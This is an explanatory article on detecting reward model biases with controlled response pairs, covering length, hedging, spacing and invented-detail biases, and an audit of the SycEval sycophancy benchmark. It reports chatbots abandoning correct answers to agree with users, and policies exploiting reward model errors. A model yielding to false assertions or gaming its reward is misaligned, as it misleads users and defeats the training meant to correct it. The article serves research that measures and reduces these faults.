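# Testing reward models for bias with controlled response pairs, and whether the results predict benchmark rankings

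## What is a reward model, and when is one biased?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for the response's quality. Most reward models are language models with extra training for this task. Developers need them because training a chatbot requires judging far more responses than people could read. Developers collect a limited number of comparisons between responses, from human annotators or other models, then train a reward model on them and use it to score the remaining responses.

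A reward model's scores have two main uses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, called the policy, to produce responses that earn higher scores. Best-of-N sampling generates N responses to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. In both cases, errors in the scores can cause faults in the responses users read.

### Training on preference pairs

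The raw material is the preference pair: one prompt with two responses, of which one carries the label "chosen" (the better) and the other "rejected" (the worse). In the usual recipe, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out, the link between scores and labels is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of response A. Then

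P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose A scores 2.3 and B scores 1.3. The difference is 1 and e^(−1) is about 0.37, so the probability that an annotator picks A is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the annotator's actual choice. The loss on this pair is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. In the second case, the training step pushes B's score up and A's down.

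The formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, and a score of 2.3 means nothing by itself. The labels also don't show why one response was preferred to the other. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions explain the same comparisons. Collecting more comparisons does not in general show which function is right.

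The standard test of a trained reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it scores the chosen response higher. Ties usually count as half, and random guessing gives 50% on average. Accuracy does not depend on how much higher the chosen response scores.

Reward models come in several forms. A scalar reward model adds one linear layer to a language model and computes a score from the model's internal representation of the prompt and response. A generative judge is a language model that is prompted to rate a response or pick the best of several, and gives its verdict in its answer. A language model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO) has an implicit reward. DPO trains the model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The implicit reward is β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which measures how much more likely response y to prompt x is under the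 trained model π than under the reference model π_ref, where β is a fixed scaling constant.

A reward model's form affects which faults to expect. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained scalar and implicit versions from the same language models on the same data. The implicit versions depended more on the particular words in a response and performed worse on paraphrased or translated responses.

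### When sensitivity to a feature is a bias

Every useful reward model scores responses based on their features. It is biased with respect to a feature when that feature changes the score more than it changes the quality of the response, or in the opposite direction. Applying this definition requires a standard of quality from outside the reward model. The definition also makes bias a matter of degree, because part of a feature's effect on the score may be justified. For example, numbered steps improve a recipe but do little for a letter of condolence.

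Lamparth and colleagues give a more precise definition. They call a feature spurious if true quality does not depend on it once the prompt and the other listed features are held fixed. They concede that length fits this definition badly, because it is a proxy for several things and may appear relevant only because it correlates with quality.

Length is a long-standing concern in the field and illustrates the difficulty well. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three sets of preference data and found strong correlations between score and length, as high as 0.72 on WebGPT, a set of long answers to open questions. When they trained a policy against the WebGPT reward model, its average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word pieces). When they compared responses of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained.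 They also trained a policy without the reward model, rewarding it only for approaching a target length. Simulated annotators preferred its responses to the untrained policy's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained with the reward model.

The correlation between length and reward may well mean that those reward models are biased, but it doesn't prove it. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that a longer answer can be better because it says more, and that their simulated annotators may prefer longer answers too. A reward model could show the same correlation whether it rewarded the number of words or the number of relevant facts.

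Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the effect of length from that of information, using GPT-4 as a generative judge. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. But an answer repeated three times, which adds length without information, lost to the single copy more often than it won. Answers lengthened with broad, unrelated detail also lost. They conclude that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. I would not extend this to scalar reward models, which they did not test. Repeating an answer three times is also an obvious defect apart from length, so a judge could penalize it and still favor answers with subtler padding.

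A length bias can also favor either longer or shorter responses. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) held correctness fixed by using correct solutions to school mathematics problems in two versions, one of about 170 words and a verbose rewrite of about 480. It measured how often five reward models scored each version above an incorrect solution. An older model favored the correct solution much more often when it was verbose. Several newer models did so less often, probably because their developers had curated the training data against verbosity and overcorrected. Both patterns are length biases under the definition above.

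### One prompt, two answers

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt about the health benefits of regular exercise. The plain answer is "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress."

In an ordinary preference dataset, this answer might be paired with a response from another language model that lists six benefits instead of three, uses bullet points, compliments the user on a good question and is ten times as long. Suppose the annotator chooses the longer response. The reason may have been the extra benefits, the list, the compliment or an impression of effort created by the length, but the label doesn't record which. A reward model can fit the label by giving weight to any of these features. Testing it on the same pair wouldn't show which ones it uses, because every explanation predicts a higher score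 for the longer response.

More pairs of the same kind do not help while the features still occur together. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from a widely used training set, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one response had list formatting, annotators had picked it 65.5% of the time. Some of that preference may be because annotators found lists clearer, and some may be because better answers happened to have lists. In either case, training on those pairs tends to push a reward model toward scoring lists higher.

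A controlled pair sets the plain answer against a padded one that gives the same three benefits in the same order: "It is worth noting that exercise, when people do it regularly, improves cardiovascular health, and that in addition it strengthens muscles and also reduces stress." The padded answer adds no new facts, list or compliment. If the reward model scores it higher, the padding is the only candidate explanation left, though a single such result could still come from a quirk of wording. The same result over a hundred different prompts is hard to explain in any other way.

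Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, put this in the language of causal inference. The quantity of interest is the average treatment effect,

E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))],

where R is the reward model's score, X is a prompt, and Y(1) and Y(0) are two versions of one response, with and without the feature and otherwise identical. Averaging the scores of whatever responses have the feature, and subtracting the average for those that lack it, estimates something else. They show how far off it can be with film reviews. They put typos only into reviews that begin with a vowel, then measured how a reward model responds to an opening vowel. The true effect should be close to zero. The plain comparison gave a penalty for vowels that grew with the number of typos, while a comparison of suitably rewritten versions stayed near zero.

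The gap was also large with real reward models and real features. Estimated effects of length shrank so much under the causal method that Reber and colleagues suggest "length bias" may be mainly a product of naive evaluation. This need not contradict the training runs described earlier, which used different reward models. Longer answers also tend to contain more of the other things a reward model scores, so a policy can raise its score by writing more even if the model does not reward length itself.

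Pairs that differ only in the feature being tested are harder to write than my padded sentence suggests. Bharadwaj and colleagues give an example in which the lengthened answer about exercise also mentions jogging, cycling, thirty minutes a day and the hormone cortisol. A reader could reasonably find it more informative than the shorter answer.

### Why a small bias matters

Suppose a stock phrase raises a response's score by 0.1 without improving its quality. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response with the phrase has a 0.525 probability of being preferred to an otherwise equal one. Few people would notice such a small preference in a table of results.

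Optimisation magnifies the bias. RLHF commonly maximises the score minus a penalty, β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from where it began. The best policy under this objective multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(score/β) and rescales. A bonus of 0.1 for a phrase therefore multiplies the odds that it appears by e^(0.1/β). With β at 0.02, the value in one of the training runs by Lamparth and colleagues, that factor is about 148, so a phrase that used to appear in 1% of responses would appear in 60%. In a pairwise test, the same bonus would give the response with the phrase a win rate of only 52.5%. The 60% figure is a rough guide, because it assumes that the phrase is unrelated to everything else in the score and that training reaches the optimum, which real runs may not.

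The same thing happens with a reward model's errors as a whole. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models. The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's scores kept rising. For best-of-N, the gold reward followed d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants, so it peaks at d = a/(2b).

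More preference data increases the achievable gain, but slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that this gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. If this relationship held exactly, doubling the gain achieved with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion. Both studies use a reward model as the gold standard, and neither isolates a specific bias such as length.

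OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which staff noticed after use of "goblin" had risen by 175%. OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. One reward signal, meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality, tended to score the versions with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. The habit then spread to responses outside that personality. OpenAI calls this a "reward signal", so it may not have been a learned reward model, but people worry about the same mechanism in reward models, and comparing outputs within a task roughly resembles using controlled pairs.

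A bias battery is a set of controlled response pairs, grouped by the fault they test for, that applies that comparison in advance. It raises the questions of whether it detects those faults and whether a reward model's results on it predict the model's rank on a benchmark not used to build the battery. The main candidate for such a benchmark is RM-Bench. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes RM-Bench as presenting correct and incorrect answers in styles that range from short and plain to long and formatted.

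A test battery could measure bias toward padding perfectly and still fail to predict benchmark rankings, if reward models lose most of their benchmark points on faulty mathematics. It could also predict rankings without measuring bias well, because stronger reward models do better on every test. Even a high rank doesn't guarantee that a reward model will train a good policy. Malik and colleagues found that results can drop sharply when the reward model and the policy descend from different base models, regardless of the reward model's leaderboard rank.

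## How do researchers decide which biases to test for?

A set of bias tests can detect only the biases it covers. A reward model could pass every test for length and flattery and still give high scores to invented quotations if nobody had written response pairs to test for them. Most ideas for tests start as someone's hunch about what raises a reward model's scores, and these hunches are usually too vague to test.

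### From a hunch to a hypothesis

The complaint that a reward model favors confident answers could fit almost any result, because it leaves open what "confident" means and which questions are affected. "Confident" could mean that an answer has no hedges such as "I think", that it claims expertise, or that its tone is forceful.

A testable hypothesis specifies a feature, the direction of its effect, a population of prompts and a result that would refute it. For example, a hypothesis about confidence could be that when a response answers a factual question wrongly, the reward model scores it higher without the words "I'm not certain, but" than with them in at least 60% of pairs.

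A short program can check for the phrase, so nobody has to argue about which responses count as confident. The test is restricted to wrong answers because a plain statement of a correct answer may be better than a hedged one, whereas hedging a wrong answer at least warns the reader. To see how the hypothesis could be refuted, suppose the test uses 400 prompts and the unhedged version wins 52% of the pairs. The 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so a true rate of 60% is very unlikely and the hypothesis fails. A result of 58% would be inconclusive.

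The hypothesis is worth testing because Fein and colleagues found that overconfidence was still a problem in the five reward models they measured. But a clear result for one phrase wouldn't show whether a reward model also favors a forceful tone, which would need a separate hypothesis.

Whether a test finds a bias can depend on which prompts it uses. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) tested seven formatting features on Skywork-V2-8B, a scalar reward model that then ranked first on the public benchmark RewardBench 2. Adding a list changed the score by an average of 0.02 over a broad mixture of 512 prompts, and by 2.30 over 64 requests for how-to guides. A researcher who used only the broad mixture would have rejected the claim that this model favors lists and missed the preference in how-to guides, though some of that preference may be justified.

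### Noticed faults and patterns in the labels

Many hypotheses about bias come from reading model outputs. OpenAI's staff, for example, noticed ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins before they traced the cause. A fault found this way has already bothered somebody, which is a good reason to test for it. But people notice only what stands out, and often only after a policy has learned the habit.

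Researchers also look for biases in preference data, because a reward model may learn patterns in its annotators' choices, such as a preference for lists. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for such patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava designed the method for text classifiers and then applied its first stages to RewardBench 2.

First, the language model GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. For each pattern, it writes a line of Python code that returns true or false for any example. A second language model checks that the code matches the description, and the researchers' software merges near-duplicate patterns. The code then runs on every example, and a statistical test, corrected for the number of patterns tried, identifies the patterns that occur more often with one label. The researchers keep a pattern only if it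 passes this test on 70% of the data and again on the remaining 30%.

Ravuru and Srivastava measure the strength of each association by an odds ratio, which divides the odds of a label among examples with the pattern by the odds among examples without it. A value of 1 means no association. These are some of the patterns that survived in RewardBench 2:

| Subset | Pattern in the response | Label it predicts | Odds ratio |
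|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.1 |
| Safety | Apologetic words such as "sorry" | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Math | An offer to help solve the problem "step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Section headers | Chosen | 2.8 |

In the subset on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns survived.

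These results describe the labels in RewardBench 2. Ravuru and Srivastava overstate them as recovering known biases of reward models, since they ran no reward model on the benchmark. In the Focus subset, long responses tend to be the worse ones, so a reward model that favors length would lose points there, and one that penalizes length without good reason would gain some. The apologies in the Safety subset probably accompany refusals of harmful requests. Refusing is often the right response, so a reward model that scores those responses higher may be correct.

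Their own experiments with classifiers show that a model may not rely on a pattern that predicts the labels in its training data. They trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They found ten patterns that predicted the labels. Then they edited each pattern out of examples without changing the correct label, and measured how much the classifier's prediction changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on only six, even though both were trained on the same data.

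The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, was a word such as "always" in the first sentence together with a word such as "never" in the second. The test found no reliable dependence on this pattern in either classifier, but with only 27 edited pairs, it could have missed a modest effect. In film reviews, words such as "stupid" and "superb" predicted the labels well, but removing them while preserving the sentiment changed the predicted probability by less than one percentage point on average. Across two sets of reviews, none of the 13 patterns that could be tested meaningfully affected the classifier's predictions.

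So a feature that predicts a dataset's labels is only a candidate bias. Such a feature in RewardBench 2 is even weaker evidence that a model is biased, because RewardBench 2 is a test set, which developers are supposed to keep out of training. BERT and RoBERTa, by contrast, had trained on the data that contained the patterns.

### Searching a reward model for its biases

Wang and colleagues start from the reward model's scores instead. They count a feature as a bias if adding it raises the reward model's score on average (that is, its average treatment effect, defined earlier, is positive) but a separate judge prefers the version with the feature in fewer than half of the pairs, with each tie counting as half a preference. The judge is the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which serves as the outside standard of quality.

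Their search runs as follows:

1. The researchers write 20 topics, such as debugging Python code or asking for affirmation of a conspiracy theory, and language models generate prompts for each. Six open language models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads several answers to one prompt, sorted by score, and suggests features that separate them. Its instructions do not mention reward model biases, since that might lead it to repeat well-known ones. The researchers also reverse the scores, so that the answers the reward model likes best appear to be the worst, which steers the suggestions toward undesirable features. After merging duplicates they keep 64 candidates.
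3. Another language model edits answers to add each candidate feature and change as little else as possible. The reward model scores the answers before and after the edit.
4. The judge compares the same two versions.
5. The researchers keep the 16 candidates with the best combinations of a high reward effect and a low judge preference. A language model writes four variations on each, and the testing starts again.

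The search tries 320 candidate biases for a topic over four rounds of variation. The researchers then retest the best ones on held-out prompts, using edits by three language models, and check by hand that those that pass are undesirable.

Applying this to Skywork-V2-8B left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. In a final test on unseen prompts, 10 of them met both conditions with statistical significance.

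The strangest bias was redundant spacing. When users asked for opinions on politics, putting three spaces between the words of a response raised its score by 1.0 to 1.3, depending on which language model made the edit. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 1.2 means the reward model gives the badly spaced version a 77% chance of being preferred, but the judge preferred it in 2% of pairs.

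The size and direction of this bias depend on the topic. Wang and colleagues measured it on all 20 topics and found effects ranging from +2.37, when users wanted a conspiracy theory affirmed, to −3.68, when they wanted a workplace email. The effect was negative on seven topics, including Python debugging and school mathematics. The unweighted average is only about 0.07, so a test battery that mixed the topics equally and reported one number would have shown almost no effect.

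Invented detail was a larger problem. On questions about plausible events that never happened, the search found that adding a short, unsourced quotation from a named official or organisation raised the reward model's score by 1.1 to 1.3. In one example, the original answer is a refusal to discuss a newspaper's publication history, and the edited answer adds a denial from an editor called Jane Doe. Wang and colleagues suspected that quotations were a special case, so they wrote a broader feature by hand that covered any specific, subtly false details about the event. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52, but the judge preferred the version with them in only 16% of pairs. An automated search can therefore find a real fault but describe it too narrowly, so a person still has to work out what the fault is.

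Some of the other findings are weaker evidence of bias. The search flagged advice to see a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory is causing distress, which raised the score by 2.5 to 3.2. In two of the three published examples, the original answer is just a refusal such as "I can't help with that," and the edit makes it much longer and adds an offer of help. The reward model may be responding to the length or the offer rather than the advice, and it isn't obvious that the longer answer is worse. The verdict depends on a single judge model, although the researchers publish examples so readers can check it.

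Wang and colleagues also tested whether the rounds of variation improved the search. They compared a five-stage search, a three-stage search and a flat search that proposed all 320 candidates at the start and kept the best, as in best-of-N sampling. The five-stage search scored highest on a measure that adds up the effects of the surviving biases and discounts near-duplicates, followed by the three-stage search and then the flat search. But they ran each version only once, and only six topics produced survivors, so they say more runs are needed. The staged searches also retested their surviving candidates on new prompts in each round, which may account for part of their advantage.

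The spacing bias suggests why varying the candidate biases could help. One sampled answer contained a typo, which led to the candidate "minor spelling or typographical errors". Adding such errors lowered the score by 0.40, and the next version, repeated words, lowered it by 0.76. The third version, extra spacing, raised it by 0.91. A flat search would probably have dropped the idea at the first negative result. It would also have been unlikely to propose triple spaces directly, because none of the sampled answers had them. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a reward model and found that the proposal step identified them most often when only some of the sampled answers had the feature.

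### One list for all models, or a search for each

A fixed list lets researchers compare reward models and attribute differences in the results to the models, because the test stays the same. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) applied the same established psycholinguistic word collections to 10 open-weight reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, and found significant differences along several dimensions of human value.

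A fixed list contains only the faults somebody foresaw, so it would probably omit one as unexpected as sensitivity to triple spacing. It also becomes less useful over time, because developers can train against the listed faults and leave others untouched.

A search tuned to one reward model can find faults that nobody foresaw. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) use the reward model as its own adversary to expose its failures, without a hand-picked list of features. This kind of search is probably the better choice for a developer who wants to repair one model.

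Searching one reward model for biases is a poor basis for ranking it against others, however. Suppose there are 100 possible faults, and reward models A and B each have 10 of them at random. A perfect search of A would find all 10 of its faults, but B would have only one of those on average, so tests built from that search would make A look ten times as biased as B. Searching B instead would reverse the result. Wang and colleagues searched only Skywork-V2-8B, so if another reward model had fewer of the biases they found, that alone wouldn't show that it was less biased overall.

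A search tuned to one model can also inflate that model's score. If A's developer retrains it against the 10 faults and then publishes the battery, A will do well because it was trained to avoid those faults, while B had no such training. A similar problem arises if researchers use Claude Sonnet 4.5 to decide which features are undesirable and then include it in the ranking as a generative judge, since its judgments will tend to agree with its earlier ones.

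One remedy is to run the same search, with the same budget, on every reward model in the ranking and then test all of them on the pooled list of biases. Another is to search only on models that will not appear in the ranking. Pooling costs more because each ranked model needs its own search. Calls to the judge were already the main expense for Wang and colleagues, who kept to one family of reward models for that reason.

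### Confirming a hypothesis on fresh prompts

Statisticians call a search for hypotheses exploratory, and a test of a hypothesis fixed in advance confirmatory. The two need separate sets of prompts. If a researcher tested 320 features at the usual 5% level and none had any real effect, about 16 would still appear significant by chance. Real effects are also more likely to make the final list when chance has exaggerated them, so effects measured during a search tend to be too large. Measuring them again on fresh prompts avoids this overestimate.

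All seven candidates that failed Wang and colleagues' final test had already passed one round of validation, which shows the value of this step. One was the use of long bullet points in ideas for TikTok videos. It raised the score by 6.37 when GPT-5 mini made the edits, but by only 0.27 and 0.99 when two other language models made them. GPT-5 mini was the only editor used during the search, so the search had probably found a quirk of that editor's rewriting. Two other failed candidates had the same pattern. The closing phrase "Hope this helps!" failed for a different reason. It reliably raised the score by about 0.9, but the judge did not favor responses with or without it, so it counted as a preference of the reward model and not as a bias.

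Fresh prompts also have to differ enough from the old ones. In the Ties subset of RewardBench 2, where a question can have several correct answers, Ravuru and Srivastava found that the names of the school houses in Harry Potter predicted the chosen label, with an odds ratio of 3.6. The pattern held up in the validation data, but they dismiss it as noise from one topic. They balance the two parts of the data by label but don't mention keeping all the answers to a prompt together, so answers to the same question could have fallen into both parts. Splitting by prompt would prevent that, and splitting by topic would be a stricter test.

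The rule also applies to handwritten hypotheses. Suppose the test of the phrase "I'm not certain, but" comes out at 52%, and the researcher then notices that the unhedged version won 70% of the pairs on medical questions. That may be a real and important bias, but the researcher singled out the medical questions after seeing the scores, so the 70% is a reason to write new medical prompts and run the test again.

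## How is a controlled pair of responses built?

The hypothesis that reward models favor confident wrong answers is a convenient example for building controlled pairs, because the responses can be single sentences.

### Matched-quality pairs and conflict pairs

Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" The answer is Canberra, though many people would guess Sydney. A matched-quality pair gives the same answer twice:

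- "The capital of Australia is Sydney."
- "I'm not certain, but the capital of Australia is Sydney."

Both responses make the same mistake, but only one hedges. If a reward model consistently prefers the plain version over many such questions, it is responding to the hedge. Hedging a wrong answer does make it slightly better, which could hide a weak bias against hedging but can't explain a preference for the plain version.

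In a conflict pair, the worse response has the attractive feature:

- "I'm not certain, but the capital of Australia is Canberra."
- "The capital of Australia is Sydney."

This pair has a right choice, so researchers can report the results as pairwise accuracy. A reward model that scores the Sydney response higher would push a policy toward confident errors.

The two designs can produce different results for the same model. Suppose a reward model adds 3 points for a correct answer and 1 point for a confident tone. It will prefer the confident version in every matched-quality pair, which reveals the bias. In the conflict pair, the plain correct answer (Canberra) gets 3 points and the confident wrong answer (Sydney) gets 1, so the model chooses correctly. A thousand conflict pairs like this would give 100% accuracy and no sign of bias. The bias lowers accuracy only when the quality gap is worth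 less than 1 point, so results on conflict pairs depend on how hard the questions are. Matched-quality pairs can detect much smaller biases, but they don't show whether a bias ever outweighs a real difference in quality.

Another weakness of conflict pairs is that the same choice can have different explanations. A reward model that chooses Sydney may favor confidence, or it may score Sydney above Canberra however the answers are phrased.

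### Four responses to one question

Scoring all four combinations of answer and phrasing separates these explanations. The table gives invented scores from three reward models:

| Response | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra, plain | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Canberra, hedged | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Sydney, plain | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Sydney, hedged | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Models B and C both fail the conflict pair, because they score plain Sydney above hedged Canberra. Model B scores Canberra higher when both answers are plain, so it fails because of the hedge. Model C scores Sydney higher with or without the hedge, so its error is factual, and hedging does not bias its scores. Model A passes the conflict pair even though it takes a point off every hedged answer.

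Fein and colleagues applied this design to reward models. They argue that an unbiased model that can do the task should rank the plain correct answer first, then the hedged correct answer, the hedged wrong answer and the plain wrong answer, with ties allowed. Every model they tested significantly preferred plain wrong answers to hedged ones. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained the hedge.

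Under that ideal order, a hedge should lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of a wrong one, so researchers need to report the two effects separately. If they averaged the effects, a model that handled hedges perfectly could get zero, the same result as a model that ignored hedges.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) shows that average accuracy can hide large changes in a judge's verdicts. It tested generative judges that marked answers as correct or incorrect using a reference answer. When the researchers added expressions of uncertainty to GPT-4's answers, the accuracy of one judge, Llama-3-8B, fell by 47.2 percentage points on correct answers and rose by 40.4 points on incorrect ones, because it marked far more answers as incorrect whether they were or not. In a test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, its overall accuracy would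 have fallen by only 3.4 points. The larger Llama-3-70B changed much less, by 3.0 and 8.3 points on the same answers.

The design extends to more than two levels of a feature, and RM-Bench uses a larger grid of this kind for style.

### Four ways to make the pairs

Researchers make controlled pairs in four main ways, each with its own typical confound (something else that changes along with the feature).

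| Method | What the researcher does | Main confound |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | Writes a sentence with blanks and fills them in for each question | Wording that accompanies the feature in every pair |
| Mechanical edit | Uses a script to add, delete or swap words | Changes in length, or text that reads oddly |
| Rewriting | Has a language model add or remove the feature | Other changes the rewriter makes, such as fixing typos |
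| Filtering | Searches existing responses for pairs that differ in the feature | Other qualities that tend to occur with the feature |

The sentences about Australia come from a template, "The capital of [country] is [city]." Templates are easy to write and give the researcher full control of the wording. But a test on 150 countries still covers only one way of hedging, and a low score might reflect a penalty for starting with "I'm" rather than for hedging. Using many phrases reduces this problem. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* used the 20 most frequent expressions of certainty and the 20 most frequent expressions of uncertainty in language model outputs, and sampled the more common ones more often.

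A controlled pair can be built by mechanically editing existing responses. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, appended a line such as "Confidence: 9" to responses from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. High scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores from 0 to 3. For matched-quality pairs, they gave two copies of one response different confidence scores. For conflict pairs, they put the high score on the rejected response and the low score on the chosen one. The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to responses with high confidence scores, whether the underlying response was a chosen or a rejected one. This is more clearly a fault for rejected responses, since a good answer may deserve high confidence.

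The models also chose the rejected response much more often in the conflict pairs than in the unedited pairs. This comparison is less controlled, because Leng and colleagues had also added an instruction about confidence scores to the prompt, which might account for some of the change. Pairs with the instruction and the same confidence score on both responses would have shown how much of the change came from the instruction.

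Adding words to hedge a response makes it longer, so a reward model that penalizes length could appear to penalize hedging. Swapping words mostly avoids this problem. "I'm quite certain that the capital of Australia is Sydney" has as many words as the hedged version. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) uses this method to set the tone of written explanations, using words such as "might" and "possibly" for a hedged tone and "definitely" and "obvious" for a confident one. The researchers assigned the tone at random, independently of whether the explanation contained an error, and checked that the swaps had not changed the length.

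Filtering avoids artificial text because both responses in a pair are existing ones, written by people or generated by models. However, good qualities tend to occur together. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) rejected filtering for studying how presentation affects AI reviews of scientific papers, because stronger papers are often more polished and confident too. A researcher can choose pairs with equal length and correctness, but this balances only the features that somebody thought to measure.

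Most features of long answers are too subtle for a script to change, so researchers often have a language model rewrite the answers. The model can also write the worse response for a conflict pair. Weakening an essay's argument without changing its style is harder than changing "Canberra" to "Sydney". *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to degrade one aspect of an answer's quality while changing as little else as possible. The paper treats the results as approximations because producing an ideal counterfactual version of a text is intractable.

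### A template that changed two things

In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) found a serious confound in SycEval, a sycophancy benchmark that tests whether language models abandon their answers when a user objects. SycEval measures chatbot behavior, not reward model scores, but it relies on the same kind of controlled comparison.

SycEval's templates vary the timing and strength of the user's objection. The user objects either before or after the model answers. The objection has four strengths, each adding to the last: a bare objection, a claim of expertise, a fabricated justification, and a fake citation. On mathematics problems, SycEval found sycophancy in 61.75% of cases when the objection came before the answer and 56.52% when it came after, and attributed the gap to timing. It found no significant difference on medical questions.

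The templates also differed in whether the user named an answer. A user who objects before the model replies has to propose an answer, but one who objects afterward can just say "I think you are wrong are you sure?" So only the early objection named an answer at the two weaker strengths, though both did at the two stronger ones. SycEval's headline figures pool all four strengths, so they mix the effect of timing with the effect of naming an answer.

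Gupta and colleagues wrote the missing version, a late objection that names an answer. They then measured how often a model's final answer matched the one the user had asserted. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 120 multiple-choice questions and sampled 20 replies to each version of each question. The model followed the user in:

- 28.2% of replies when the objection came late and named no answer
- 77.1% when it came late and named one
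- 44.0% when it came early and named one

SycEval compares 44.0% for early objections with 28.2%, which makes early objections look 15.8 percentage points more persuasive. When both objections name an answer, the figures are 44.0% for early objections and 77.1%, so early objections are 33.1 points less persuasive.

They repeated the test with two other models and with free-form answers. In the free-form tests they kept SycEval's own datasets, and a second language model graded the replies. The effects are in percentage points:

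| Model and format | Effect of naming an answer | Effect of objecting early, when both objections name an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free-form | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

Naming an answer mattered in all five tests, and the effect of timing reversed in three. The results by strength support this explanation. In Llama's free-form test, adding a named answer to the late objection had an effect of 49.5 points at the lowest strength and 47.5 at the next. At the two highest strengths, where the original template already named an answer, the effects were 5.9 and 4.3 points, and neither was significant.

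Gupta and colleagues also found that the position of a formatting instruction could matter. On the same 36 questions, moving the instruction from the objection into the question made Qwen2.5-3B give in 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. This evidence is weaker because the instruction's wording changed slightly with its position, and the difference between the models was not significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. When the researchers moved an identical sentence in the free-form test, Llama gave in 5.1 points less often and Qwen3-4B barely changed.

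The audit used three small open-weight models, while SycEval tested proprietary ones, so we can't infer from it what SycEval's published gap would have been without the confound. But it does show that the original comparison can't support a conclusion about timing. Anyone who read the two templates side by side would also have seen the flaw, and doing so is a quick precaution for any bias battery.

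### Rewriting a response twice

A language model told to change one feature usually changes others too. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o corrected typos even when told to change only the target feature. Their method, RATE, reduces the resulting error by comparing two rewrites, rather than a rewrite and the original.

For a response that has the feature, the procedure is:

1. A language model rewrites the response to remove the feature.
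2. The language model rewrites that version to put the feature back.
3. The reward model scores both rewritten versions, and the researcher subtracts the score without the feature from the score with it.

For a response that lacks the feature, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it.

One film review from their experiment with opening vowels and typos, described earlier, shows why this helps. The original review began with "It", was full of typos and scored −7.6. The first rewrite dropped the "It", as instructed, but also fixed the typos, and scored −5.6. The second rewrite restored the "It", kept the corrected spelling and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that it has no effect.

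In symbols, let Re(y, 1) be response y rewritten to have the feature, Re(y, 0) be y rewritten to lack it, and R be the reward model's score. The estimated effect for one response is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if y has the feature, and

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it does not.

The average over all the responses estimates the average treatment effect. Researchers can also average the originally confident and originally cautious responses separately. These two averages may differ, because removing confidence may not have the same effect as adding it.

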